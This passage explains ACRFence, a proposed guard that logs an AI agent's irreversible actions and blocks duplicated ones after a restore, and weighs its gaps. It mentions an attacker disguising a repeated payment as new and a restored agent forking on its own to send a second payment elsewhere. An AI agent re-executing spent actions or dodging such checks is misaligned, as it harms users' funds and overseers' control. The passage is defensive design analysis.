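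ACRFence proposes putting a program between the agent and its tools to record every action that can't be undone. After a restore, a small language model compares each new request with this log. If only incidental details such as the reference or the time differ, the program returns the recorded result without acting again. If the recipient or another important detail differs, the program blocks the request, shows the earlier action and requires an explicit fork with a new branch identifier. The program also warns an agent that is about to reuse a spent approval.

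This lets an agent try something different after a restore, which a plain replay of the log would prevent. But Zheng and colleagues had not built the program, so nobody has measured how often the small model would be wrong. The model might mistake a legitimate second payment for a repeat, or an attacker might disguise a repeat as a new request. The comparison also runs only after a restore, so the design would need to check every request to cover two copies running at once.

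ACRFence doesn't specify who may declare the fork. If the restored agent can declare it alone, it could then send a second payment to someone else. If only the user can declare it, the agent has to wait for the user, but the user sees the first payment before approving another.
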